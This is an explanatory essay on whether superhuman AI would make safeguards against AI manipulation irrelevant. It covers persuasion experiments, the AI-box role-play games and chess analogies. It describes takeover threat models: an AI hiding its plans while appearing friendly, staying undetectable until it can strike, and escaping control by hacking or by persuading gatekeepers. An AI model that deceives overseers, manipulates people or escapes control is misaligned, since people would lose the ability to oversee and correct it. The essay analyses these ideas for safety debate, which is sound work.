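# Would superhuman general intelligence make safeguards against AI manipulation irrelevant?

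## What is the disagreement about?

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can change people's minds. Researchers measure this by asking people how much they agree with a statement, letting them talk with a model, and asking again. A fraudster, a propagandist or an AI system with its own aims could use the same ability, so some companies test for it before they release a model, and some governments restrict how people use it. People disagree about how useful these safeguards would be if AI systems became far more intelligent than humans.

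Some people think safeguards against manipulation would be of very little use against a superhuman general intelligence. They argue that if its makers blocked one tactic, a sufficiently intelligent system would find another they had not thought of, or achieve its goals without persuading anybody. Others reply that a persuader needs practice on real people, information about the person it is trying to persuade, and some of that person's time and trust, and that it is not obvious that reasoning alone can supply any of these.

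The answer matters beyond advertising and elections. The talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes influence over people as part of many other dangers, including the theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the model) and the loss of human control over AI. Many of the ways an AI system could do serious harm involve a person who agrees to help.

### The terms

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether or not anyone intends it. Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they leave out intention on purpose. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing in 2022 whether the company's conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient,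 although Google had never wanted it to argue that.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), treats it as one part of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which people change their minds only if the evidence holds up to their own scrutiny. A pensions adviser who lays out the fees is using rational persuasion, but inventing a deadline would be manipulation. The study also distinguishes manipulation from the related ideas of coercion (taking options away by force) and nudging (rearranging the options, as when a canteen puts the fruit at eye level).

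The same paper distinguishes harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The invented deadline wrongs the saver even if she ignores it, but it causes harm in the outcome only if she acts on it and is worse off as a result. In the paper's data, how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so counting those cues is a poor substitute for measuring their effects.

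General intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and plan well across most kinds of task. People disagree about whether any such single ability exists. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Scott Alexander responds by citing Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one common factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to trivia to software engineering. This is good evidence that abilities rise together in AI, but it doesn't show whether the ability to win people over rises with them.

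A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in general intelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects such systems, describes AI that can do approximately everything better than you in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), but adds that this means neither omnipotence nor omniscience. Someone who believes in superintelligence can therefore still ask what it would be unable to do. American readers may meet the word in a much looser sense. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to everything the old one covered. That includes today's chatbots, which are not superintelligent in the sense used in the argument about persuasion.

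A manipulation-specific safeguard, finally, is a measure aimed at an AI's persuasive ability or conduct in particular. There are three common types:

- A persuasion test. Akbulut and colleagues ran one on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants marked their view on a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100, then either chatted with the model for at least five turns or read information cards, and then marked their view again. The difference between the chatting group's change and the card readers' change is the attitude shift.
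- A ban on certain techniques. A rule might forbid a shop's chatbot to tell customers that only two coats are left when the warehouse is full. The European Union's AI Act contains a ban of this type, limited to cases of significant harm.
- A disclosure label, such as a line at the top of a chat window that tells customers they are talking to a machine.

Cutting an AI system off from the internet is a safeguard too, but it is not specific to manipulation, since it also hinders hacking, theft and everything else that needs a connection.

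### Three claims in one

People who say that a superintelligence could talk its way past any safeguard usually have in mind one or more of three claims. The first is that intelligence brings persuasive skill, the second is that persuasive skill brings control over people, and the third is that a superintelligence would not need persuasion at all. Each can be true or false independently of the others.

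One disagreement is about how much skill at persuasion depends on general intelligence. Persuasion might be like chess, where a better thinker beats a worse one, or it might be more like selling cars, where a brilliant physicist has no obvious edge over someone with twenty years' experience. If it is like selling cars, a system could be superhuman at mathematics and only average at persuading people.

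Skill at persuasion does not automatically bring control over what people do in response. Upton Sinclair was a very effective writer, and he meant his novel *The Jungle* to win Americans over to socialism, but as Burtell and Woodside recall, it got them to demand food safety standards instead. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay from the online debate about AI risk, reports a friend's more general version of this doubt: power is something like an efficient market, in which others quickly notice and counter any new way of gaining it. People grow suspicious and push back, whereas software stays open to an attack until somebody patches it. The essay disagrees, pointing to the dictators who succeeded anyway.

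Skill at manipulation could also be enough to control people but depend little on intelligence. A companion chatbot of modest intelligence that had practised on hundreds of millions of users, and had kept track of what worked, might steer them better than a far more intelligent system that had never interacted with people. The danger would then come from the practice, and rules about who may train persuasive systems, and on which people, would matter a great deal.

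The remaining claim is about bypass, which means getting an outcome without persuading anyone, for example by paying, hacking or building. A system that can earn or steal large sums, break into computers and hire whomever it needs has little need to persuade people. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* says there are probably faster paths to power than persuasion, and sets them aside only for the sake of the argument. But bypass could fail where skill and control succeed. As long as an AI system depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, it needs their cooperation, and persuasion is one of the main ways to get it.

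Intelligence would therefore make manipulation-specific safeguards irrelevant only if skill and control both hold, or if bypass holds by itself. Much of the debate goes wrong by treating arguments about persuasion as if they settled bypass, or the reverse. Whether a machine could talk a sensible person into disaster is a separate question from whether a superintelligence could hack its way to power.

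### How persuasive is "super"?

Superpersuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the most persuasive humans. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the phrase is loosely defined. Some people who use it include bribery, blackmail and even drugs, while others picture ordinary conversation with a magical success rate and dismiss the idea. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, takes a wide view that includes deception, capturing attention, building relationships and inventing new ideologies or religions. Linch's examples all work through communication, so they count as persuasion in the sense used above, but bribery works through money and counts as bypass.

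A ladder of five levels from the 2026 online debate makes it easier to see who is claiming what.

| Level | What the AI could do |
|---|---|
| Subhuman | Win people over on some matters, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesman |
| Ordinary human | Do as well as a relative who really wants something, or the best salesman at the local car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Match the most persuasive people in history, and give followers aims they would never otherwise have had |
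| Hypnotic | Go well beyond any human, within limits: either by giving huge numbers of people a charismatic leader fitted to each of them, or by getting individuals to do some things they would never normally do, through means that look uncanny |
| Arbitrary behavioural control | Make a listener do anything the body is capable of, down to moving one arm an inch to the left |

The ladder's author thinks AI persuasion could reach about halfway up the fourth level. The author considers it possible for an AI to tailor charisma to each person and repeat this across a population, because that multiplies something humans already do. The author would be surprised by anything uncanny, and very surprised by arbitrary control, because a brain may be too chaotic to steer precisely and a conversation may carry too little information in either direction. This is one person's judgement, written in a day,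 and no experiment has tested the upper levels. The order of the levels is more useful than the author's exact cutoff.

Distinguishing these levels is useful because people who seem to contradict each other are often making claims about different ones. The economist Bryan Caplan has said he is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is denying the top level, or something close to it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies only on the third. It argues that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte gained enough power to get whatever weapons and factories they wanted built, and that an AI could back many ambitious humans and drop the ones who got nowhere. This argument would stand even if Caplan were entirely right about the ten words.

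It is sometimes unclear which level a speaker means. On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that many people, perhaps including himself, would get "one-shotted", gaming slang for losing to a single attack, by super-persuasive superintelligences. IBTimes UK noted in *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) that he offered no evidence that such systems exist. His remark could describe a sentence that overrides the will about as well as it could describe an extremely good sales pitch.

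Linch rates present systems on a similar scale, which runs from the median human through the median professional and the human peak to superhuman. His best guess in autumn 2026 was that AI stood somewhere between the median human and the median professional. He would have placed it higher based on laboratory experiments alone, but he gave more weight to how little AI persuasion seemed to be achieving in the world. His estimate corresponds roughly to the second level of the five-level ladder, so arguments about the third or fourth level concern systems that do not exist yet.

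### Persuasion as a chain

Burtell and Woodside draw on 1953 work by Carl Hovland and colleagues, who named four factors that decide whether persuasion succeeds: the communicator (including how trustworthy they seem and what they can offer), the content of the message, the leanings of the audience, and how long the effect lasts. If we put these in the order of a real attempt and add what a laboratory usually takes care of, we get seven steps. The persuader, whether human or AI, has to reach a person, hold their attention, know enough about them, choose a message, win their trust, overcome their resistance, and turn their new belief into action.

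Suppose an AI system is trying to get an accounts clerk to change the bank details of one of her firm's suppliers. Its email has to get past the spam filter, and she has to read beyond the first line. The system needs to identify the supplier she deals with and her manager, and come up with a story that makes the change sound routine. She has to believe that the message comes from the supplier. Her firm requires her to ring the supplier back on a known number, so the system has to persuade her not to. Finally, she has to make the change, not just agree that it sounds reasonable.

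If each of the seven links in the chain holds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole attempt succeeds with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If one link is weak, and the message gets through to only one person in ten, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 5%. Perfecting the other six links would raise it only to 10%. The weak link is a bottleneck, meaning a requirement that limits the result however good the other parts are.

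The numbers are invented, and real links are not independent, because someone who trusts you resists less. How much a bottleneck protects us also depends on whether the AI needs one specific person or just somebody. A 5% chance of success is poor if it needs a particular clerk, but if any clerk will do and it can write to a million of them, 5% is about 50,000 successes.

For each link, the question is whether more intelligence would make it less of a limit on the system, and how. Choosing the message mostly takes thinking, so more intelligence should directly improve it. The gain in knowledge of the target is less clear, because a more intelligent system can infer more from existing records but cannot read a record that nobody made. Better reasoning also does not add hours to the clerk's day, though a smarter system might get more of her attention by buying advertising or by becoming the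 assistant she already consults every morning. The means matter because other people can refuse to hand over money, data and access, and a safeguard that controls these does not depend on anyone guessing the system's next argument.

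## Why would enough intelligence make particular tactics irrelevant?

Suppose a company trains its chatbot never to invent a deadline or pretend to be human. With today's systems, that removes two ways of manipulating people. There are two arguments that the same rules would make almost no difference to a superintelligence. The mastery argument is that it would find other ways to win people over, and the bypass argument is that it wouldn't need to win them over at all.

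### The mastery argument

The mastery argument treats persuasion as one more skill that a good enough learner can pick up. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A superintelligence learns, predicts and plans far better than the best humans at most kinds of task.
2. Skill at persuading people depends mainly on learning, predicting and planning.
3. So a superintelligence that lacked this skill could acquire it, and would end up far better at it than any human.
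4. A persuader that good would have many different ways to get people to do what it wanted.
5. Blocking some of those ways would therefore leave it with enough others.

The best-known version of this argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who devotes a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists six of them and how each would help an AI system trying to take control of the world.

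| Superpower | What the system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
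| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that could out-argue any single politician or salesman would be superpersuasive, but it would not have the social manipulation superpower unless it could outdo all of them together, along with the advertising agencies and the intelligence services.

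Bostrom doesn't assume that a system would start with all six. He claims that a system skilled enough at improving its own intelligence could get the rest, because "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach" (quoted in a blog's 2020 chapter summary of *Superintelligence*). *Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's guide to an earlier chapter, explains that a system's direct reach is the set of tasks it is already suited to, and its indirect reach also includes the tasks it could do after building the abilities it lacks. A single very deep thinker and a huge, well-organised crowd of ordinary ones are good at different things, but Bostrom thinks each could eventually create the other, so their indirect reach is the same.

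If he is right, an AI system with no social skill could still become a dangerous persuader. If it were superb at machine learning, it could study the psychology literature, design a training programme, and build a version of itself that was good with people. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, this happens before anyone sees a threat. Researchers build an early system that helps to improve itself. It becomes the main force behind its own progress and perhaps gains whichever superpowers it lacked. It then plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only after that. A persuasion test at the start of this process would be weak evidence of how persuasive the final system would be.

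There is some evidence that AI models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. For example, Ruan and his co-authors found a common factor behind most of the variation in models' test scores. There is also evidence that a machine can acquire a skill very fast. *The Problem*, a 2025 statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, cites AlphaGo Zero. This program went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to far surpassing every human player in three days, without seeing any human games. But Go has exact rules for who has won, so the program could play against itself and learn from every result. There is no such rule for whether a stranger would believe a story. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can learn quickly when it has feedback, but it doesn't show how much feedback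 about people a superintelligence would have or need. The argument also assumes that persuasive skill can rise far above the human level.

### Three meanings of intelligence

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum post, disputes the starting point of the mastery argument. It says Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity similar to IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. The post rates all six superpowers as highly likely in the first sense, because handling people is one of the things humans can do. It rates them as highly unlikely in the other two, since a brilliant planner might still be bad with language and people.

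The post objects that Bostrom needs "intelligence" to mean different things at different points. He needs the broad meaning so that intelligence includes social manipulation. But he also expects intelligence to grow explosively as the system improves itself, and the post says this makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity. A bundle of unrelated skills might have to be improved one at a time.

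One reader replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the human mind might explain nearly all of our reasoning ability. His example was Tim Ferriss, an author who learned languages, invested successfully and wrote a bestseller by using a handful of general rules about learning. Another reader answered that many people follow rules like these and we hear only from the few who succeed.

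The Ferriss example adds little, but the point about improving several abilities at once is sound, because a developer or an AI could work on social skill directly. The critique shows that calling a system intelligent doesn't imply that it is persuasive, but a very intelligent system could still be persuasive.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI use "superintelligence" for a machine that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Such a machine would very probably out-persuade us, because persuading is a mental task. But it doesn't follow from the definition that the first system to outclass humans at science will also outclass them at persuasion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others.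 If they are right, AI systems could be superhuman at many things for a long time before they are superhuman at persuasion.

Even great skill might bring less power than Bostrom expects. He argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objects that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks why not to an elephant and a mouse. One member of the reading group added that people 20,000 years ago had little of our power, and that accumulated knowledge made most of the difference. This gives Davis only limited support, because an AI system trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

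### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky once tried to test part of the mastery argument with a role-play. People had suggested keeping a powerful AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky thought a smarter-than-human AI would talk its way out. Others couldn't imagine anything it could say that would make them open the box, so he offered to play the AI himself.

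In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell, and in July against David McFadzean. Each opponent was the gatekeeper, the person with the power to let the AI out. Each game was a private chat lasting at least two hours, and Yudkowsky promised to pay $10 in the first and $20 in the second if he was still in the box at the end. Both gatekeepers let him out.

These games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time. Afterwards Yudkowsky published a fuller set, and said that he had kept to the AI player's part of it in both games:

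- The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, though promises and threats inside the story are allowed.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and willingly. Tricking someone into typing the words doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
- The AI player decides the results of any test inside the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one and it works.
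- The gatekeeper decides alone, without consulting friends or a committee.
- Neither player reveals what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky later played three more games for much higher stakes, after people offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and stopped. In 2013 a forum user called Tuxedage took up the game. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes Tuxedage's win as the AI against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, under altered rules that forbade gatekeepers to ignore the AI's messages or multitask. Tuxedage then lost to two gatekeepers who had paid to play, one of them after two and a half hours and about 13,000 words. By the end of the year Tuxedage reported three wins and three losses. Other gatekeepers have given in since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a first-person account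 of one such loss.

The games show that people who have resolved to refuse can sometimes be persuaded, but they give very little idea of how often this would happen. Players volunteered, many were already fascinated by the subject, and nobody kept a full record of the games that the AI lost. Tuxedage wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and called AI wins a statistical anomaly. Yudkowsky himself describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

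Secrecy makes them even harder to interpret. A winning argument might have been about the game itself, for example that letting the AI out would make other people take the danger seriously, which would be useless to a real AI. The low stakes are also a problem. A gatekeeper who opens an imaginary box loses $10, and Yudkowsky won less often once the stakes rose. The gatekeeper he beat in the first high-stakes game later said that curiosity about his methods had mattered, but the money hadn't.

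The rules help the AI by guaranteeing it two hours of one person's attention, keeping other people out of the decision, and letting the AI player lie freely. But the player is only human, has only a few hours, and can't offer real bribes or win by tricking the gatekeeper into a release the gatekeeper didn't intend. It's hard to say whether the advantages or the handicaps matter more. SoundLogic later described having gone through a temporary phase of wanting to release the AI, and after some thought no longer agreed with the decision to do so. In a real case, a temporary phase might be all an AI needed to get released.

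### The bypass argument

The AI-box rules exclude hacking, bribery and theft, but a real AI system might use all of them. The bypass argument starts from there:

1. A superintelligence could make or steal money, break into computers and develop new technology far better than people can.
2. With these it could get most of what it wanted without anyone's agreement.
3. People would be unable to stop it in time.
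4. So it would succeed even if it couldn't persuade anybody of anything.
5. Safeguards against manipulation would therefore make no difference to the outcome.

If psychologists proved that no speaker, however clever, can change a determined listener's mind, that would refute the mastery argument without weakening the bypass argument. Bostrom's list of superpowers includes escaping human control as a use of both social manipulation and hacking, so a system that couldn't persuade people to release it could look for a flaw in the software.

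MIRI gives the most detailed account of why people would be unable to stop a superintelligence. It asks us to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that technology wouldn't advance at the same rate, because inventors have to test things. It compares this to driving to the grocery shop in a car that goes a hundred times faster, when you would still have to walk round the shop. But it argues that good thinkers need fewer tests. Software developers can try several designs in a day, whereas the designers of a space probe plan carefully and run simulations because each real test is slow and expensive. A superintelligence could plan everything as carefully as a space probe, and could favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker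 to experiment with.

This is a good reason to expect fewer tests, but it leaves open how many would remain. Space-probe designers can rely on simulations because physicists know the laws of motion very well. Where nobody has a good model, even a faster thinker has to run a test and wait for the result.

Human consent also matters at several points before a superintelligence could bypass people. While people can switch a system off, it needs them to choose not to. Its makers decide whether to release it and connect it to the internet, and customers decide whether to give it their files and bank details. Courts and registries settle who owns a factory, and a legislature can order a data centre to close. A superintelligence might get around these controls by copying itself to other computers, hiring people as a front or, eventually, ignoring the law. Until it succeeded, it would depend on people's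 agreement.

MIRI's own scenario includes a period like this, in which MIRI expects a superintelligence to "make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". A system becomes indispensable because people choose to rely on it, and a manipulative system could influence that choice. The bypass argument is therefore much more convincing for a system that has already escaped and has plenty of money and computers than for one that still runs on its makers' machines.

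### Predicting the winner without the moves

One objection to both arguments is that we shouldn't believe in a winning speech or a fatal invention that nobody can describe. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answer with an analogy to chess. You can predict that you'll lose to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, even though you can't predict which moves it will play. If you could predict its moves, you would be as good as Stockfish.

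Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the book separates "hard calls" about the path events will take, which small changes can alter completely, from "easy calls" about where they will end up. For example, nobody can track each molecule of an ice cube in a glass of water, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that the book treats human loss of control over superhuman AI as an easy call, at least by default. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than we do.

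The analogy implies that a list of forbidden tactics would do little to constrain a superhuman AI. If you put an obstacle in front of Stockfish, it changes its plan. Forbidding it to use one particular trap would barely reduce its chances of winning, because it has so many other ways to win. MIRI says real life has far more options than chess, so we could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of them.

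Gaps in a list of forbidden tactics add up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has 60 tactics nobody thought to forbid, and each has an independent 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. This assumes that the system can keep trying after every failure. If it tries the tactics one after another, and each failed attempt has an even chance of getting it caught and shut down, its overall chance of success falls to just under 10%, and extra tactics barely raise it. MIRI expects a superintelligence to try many approaches at once, which would weaken this protection. Still, the example shows that a safeguard can help without anticipating the tactic, provided that somebody notices the failures.

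A list can also work when there are very few options to cover. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post about chess programs that play with missing pieces, includes a comment from someone who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games. This player lost repeatedly to a program missing its queen, but won within nine games against one missing both bishops and both knights, half of the pieces on its back row. Once only a few pieces remained, the program had so few possible moves that the player could check each one for danger. Similarly, a list of forbidden tactics is much more likely to work against a system that can send only short answers to one trained operator than against one that can contact anyone by any means.

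### Playing without a queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal challenged the chess analogy by playing Stockfish with some of the engine's pieces removed. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared humanity's chances against a superior AI to an amateur's chances against a grandmaster. titotal is an amateur rated around 1100, and the version of Stockfish used was rated about 3549. Those ratings imply that titotal would win roughly one in 1.3 million even games.

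| Missing from Stockfish | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| One rook | 2% |

The weaker player wins if its advantage in resources is large enough, and titotal thinks this will be true of any contest. A rogue AI that people caught early might depend on them for electricity and computers while facing all of the world's armies. titotal admits that the real world also has secrets, betrayals and new technology, which favour the more intelligent side. A reader objected that a superintelligence would hide the conflict until it had made sure of winning.

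Newer chess results make titotal's queen example look less reassuring. The Leela Chess Zero project has built programs specially for games in which they start with fewer pieces than their opponents. Its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games, with prize money, in which one of these programs started without a rook against strong club players and masters. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved quickly and played up to twelve games at once on a home computer. In each of its losses, the opponent had an accuracy score of at least 97%. According to the project, when the program starts without a queen in fast games, a person now needs to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title just below grandmaster, to break even.

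A missing queen is crushing for Stockfish but manageable for Leela, partly because Leela's games were faster and people make more mistakes in fast games. Training also matters. Stockfish plans for an opponent who replies well, and a player without a queen has little hope against good replies. Leela's developers trained their programs against other programs that imitate human play, including its mistakes, so they learned to keep the position complicated until a person slips. The size of handicap that keeps us safe therefore depends on how well the machine can predict our errors as well as how well it plays.

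For persuasion, this supports both sides. It suggests that a system with a good model of human weaknesses could overcome disadvantages that look decisive. But Leela got that model from training against imitations of people, not from being better at chess. The humans also did much better when they had more time. Leela's results were about 600 rating points lower in slow games than in fast ones.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position that a person can see is a draw, but that Stockfish evaluates as a win for itself. Stockfish still beats everyone, so a system can have blind spots and be unbeatable in practice. But a reader commenting on the forum version of titotal's post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, points out that chess has no luck or hidden information. In the real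 world, greater intelligence might give an advantage only on average over a long time. A brilliant person and a dull one would do about equally badly at predicting the weather on a particular day next year, and a struggle for control of the world might happen only once.

The chess experiments do show the difference between forbidding a move and removing a piece. Banning false deadlines is like forbidding a move, since a clever system finds another tactic. Denying a system money, private data or unsupervised contact with people is more like removing a piece, and it works without anyone predicting what the system would have done. Unlike a removed piece, though, money and access can come back if someone agrees to hand them over.

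### Does it need to be all-powerful?

Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI in the Trump White House, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years. But he thinks people who fear superintelligence have greatly exaggerated what intelligence can do. In his 2026 essay *2023*, he argues that intelligence is "neither omniscience nor omnipotence".

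Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and gives examples of what he thinks it can't do without more data. He doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, brought up by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because nobody can work out most facts about the world from first principles. He also thinks that if a dry planet were about to gain rain and seasons, no intelligence could work out exactly where every river would be in fifty years any faster than the planet formed them. Scientists and businesses usually improve their understanding by trying things out, which takes time and money. A lot of knowledge also isn't written down, and no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything the company knows about making chips.

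Ball concludes that a hostile superintelligence would probably fail to take over the world even if nobody had built any safeguards against it. It would need to acquire capital, deal with systems too complex to predict, discover things people had deliberately hidden, and get past recurring procedures that involve human oversight. He doesn't claim that any one of these obstacles would stop it, but he thinks the combination probably would.

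Ball's critics say he has answered a claim they don't make. *What if superintelligence is just weak* argues that an AI wouldn't have to be all-powerful, only better than us. The post says that someone who adopts a tiger cub should think about what it will be able to do in a year, and that someone who builds AI should likewise picture a future in which it runs the armed forces, the laboratories and a billion robots. One reader added that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. Another thought it far from obvious that something well short of superintelligence could kill everyone.

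A reader commenting on Ball's essay argues that predicting every river on a planet is much harder than doing all the work in a modern economy, which humans already do without supernatural foresight. In *AI 2027*, a widely read takeover scenario, the AI relies on fairly ordinary politics, a huge industrial build-up and biological weapons. The reader concedes that takeover would be unlikely if AI systems couldn't do every job the economy needs, because they couldn't survive without us. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many of those jobs AI will be able to do.

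The critics have the stronger argument on that narrower question. Ball's examples show that no amount of intelligence can solve some problems, but he doesn't show that taking power is one of them, and people have taken power many times with ordinary intelligence. His critics haven't shown that an AI would succeed, either. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists this among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

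If Ball is right that intelligence alone can't supply what a superintelligence would lack, safeguards against manipulation matter more than they would if he were wrong. Most of the things he lists belong to people. Investors hold the capital, engineers have the unwritten knowledge, and officials carry out the oversight. An AI would find it harder to bypass these people, so persuading them would be more valuable to it. For example, a system that couldn't deduce how TSMC makes its chips could try to get TSMC's engineers to explain it. Another of Ball's readers makes a similar point, saying that an AI would only have to be a superhuman manipulator that took power as a human dictator does.

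## Do more capable models persuade better?

One premise of the mastery argument is that skill at persuasion depends mainly on learning, predicting and planning. If that is true, AI models that are more capable in general should also be more persuasive. Researchers have tested this on existing models in several very large experiments since 2024. More capable models are usually somewhat more persuasive, but much of the difference between weak and strong persuaders comes from other factors, such as special training and how much the model writes.

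### Bigger models writing a single message

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April and May 2024 that tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults. The researchers measured a model's size by its parameters, the numbers set during training. Twenty-two of the models were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. These had all received the same extra training in following instructions, so size was the main difference between them. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret. Participants read either one message of about 200 words on a policy question or no message, then rated how much they agreed with the policy.

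A message from a model of average size shifted attitudes by 5.8 points out of 100. Larger models persuaded better, by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of their parameter count (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87). The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a model with ten times as many parameters gains about 2.9 points. Returns therefore diminish as models grow. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds about 2.9 points, but gaining another 2.9 requires 700 billion.

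A curve that flattens even faster fitted the data slightly better. It implies that a model with 30 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by only 1.25 points. But another common curve, a power law, fitted almost as well and implies a gain of perhaps 5 points. The experiment can't show which is right, because the researchers had no models that big to test.

In the same study, size may have helped because small models often wrote garbled text, wandered off topic or failed to argue for their assigned side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The two biggest models already had perfect scores for coherence and staying on topic, so future models can't gain anything more that way. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and coherence might be a proxy for something unmeasured. A short message also gives a model little chance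 to use its intelligence, since the model can't ask the reader a question or answer an objection.

### What made chatbots more persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations ran two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. The design let the researchers estimate how much each of several changes added to the shift in participants' attitudes.

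| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method applied to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.4 |
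| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The estimate for computing power is fairly precise, with an interval from 1.07 to 2.13 points. The effect was just as clear among open models that had all received the same later training, but commercial models showed no reliable link between scale and persuasiveness. Although GPT-4.5 is probably much larger than GPT-4o, it shifted attitudes by 10.5 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

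The figure for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was only 8.6 points. The two versions were the same size but differed in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after its initial, general training. On the paper's fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, slightly less than this update did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made no measurable difference. Their second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's view. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model rated highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to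 about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Another experiment found the reverse about training methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested its written arguments on 835 Americans. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments improved its results by 0.3 standard deviations, a small effect, while further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. This experiment deserves less weight than the British one because it was much smaller and found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other research. But in both experiments, targeted training made a small model more persuasive without making it generally more intelligent.

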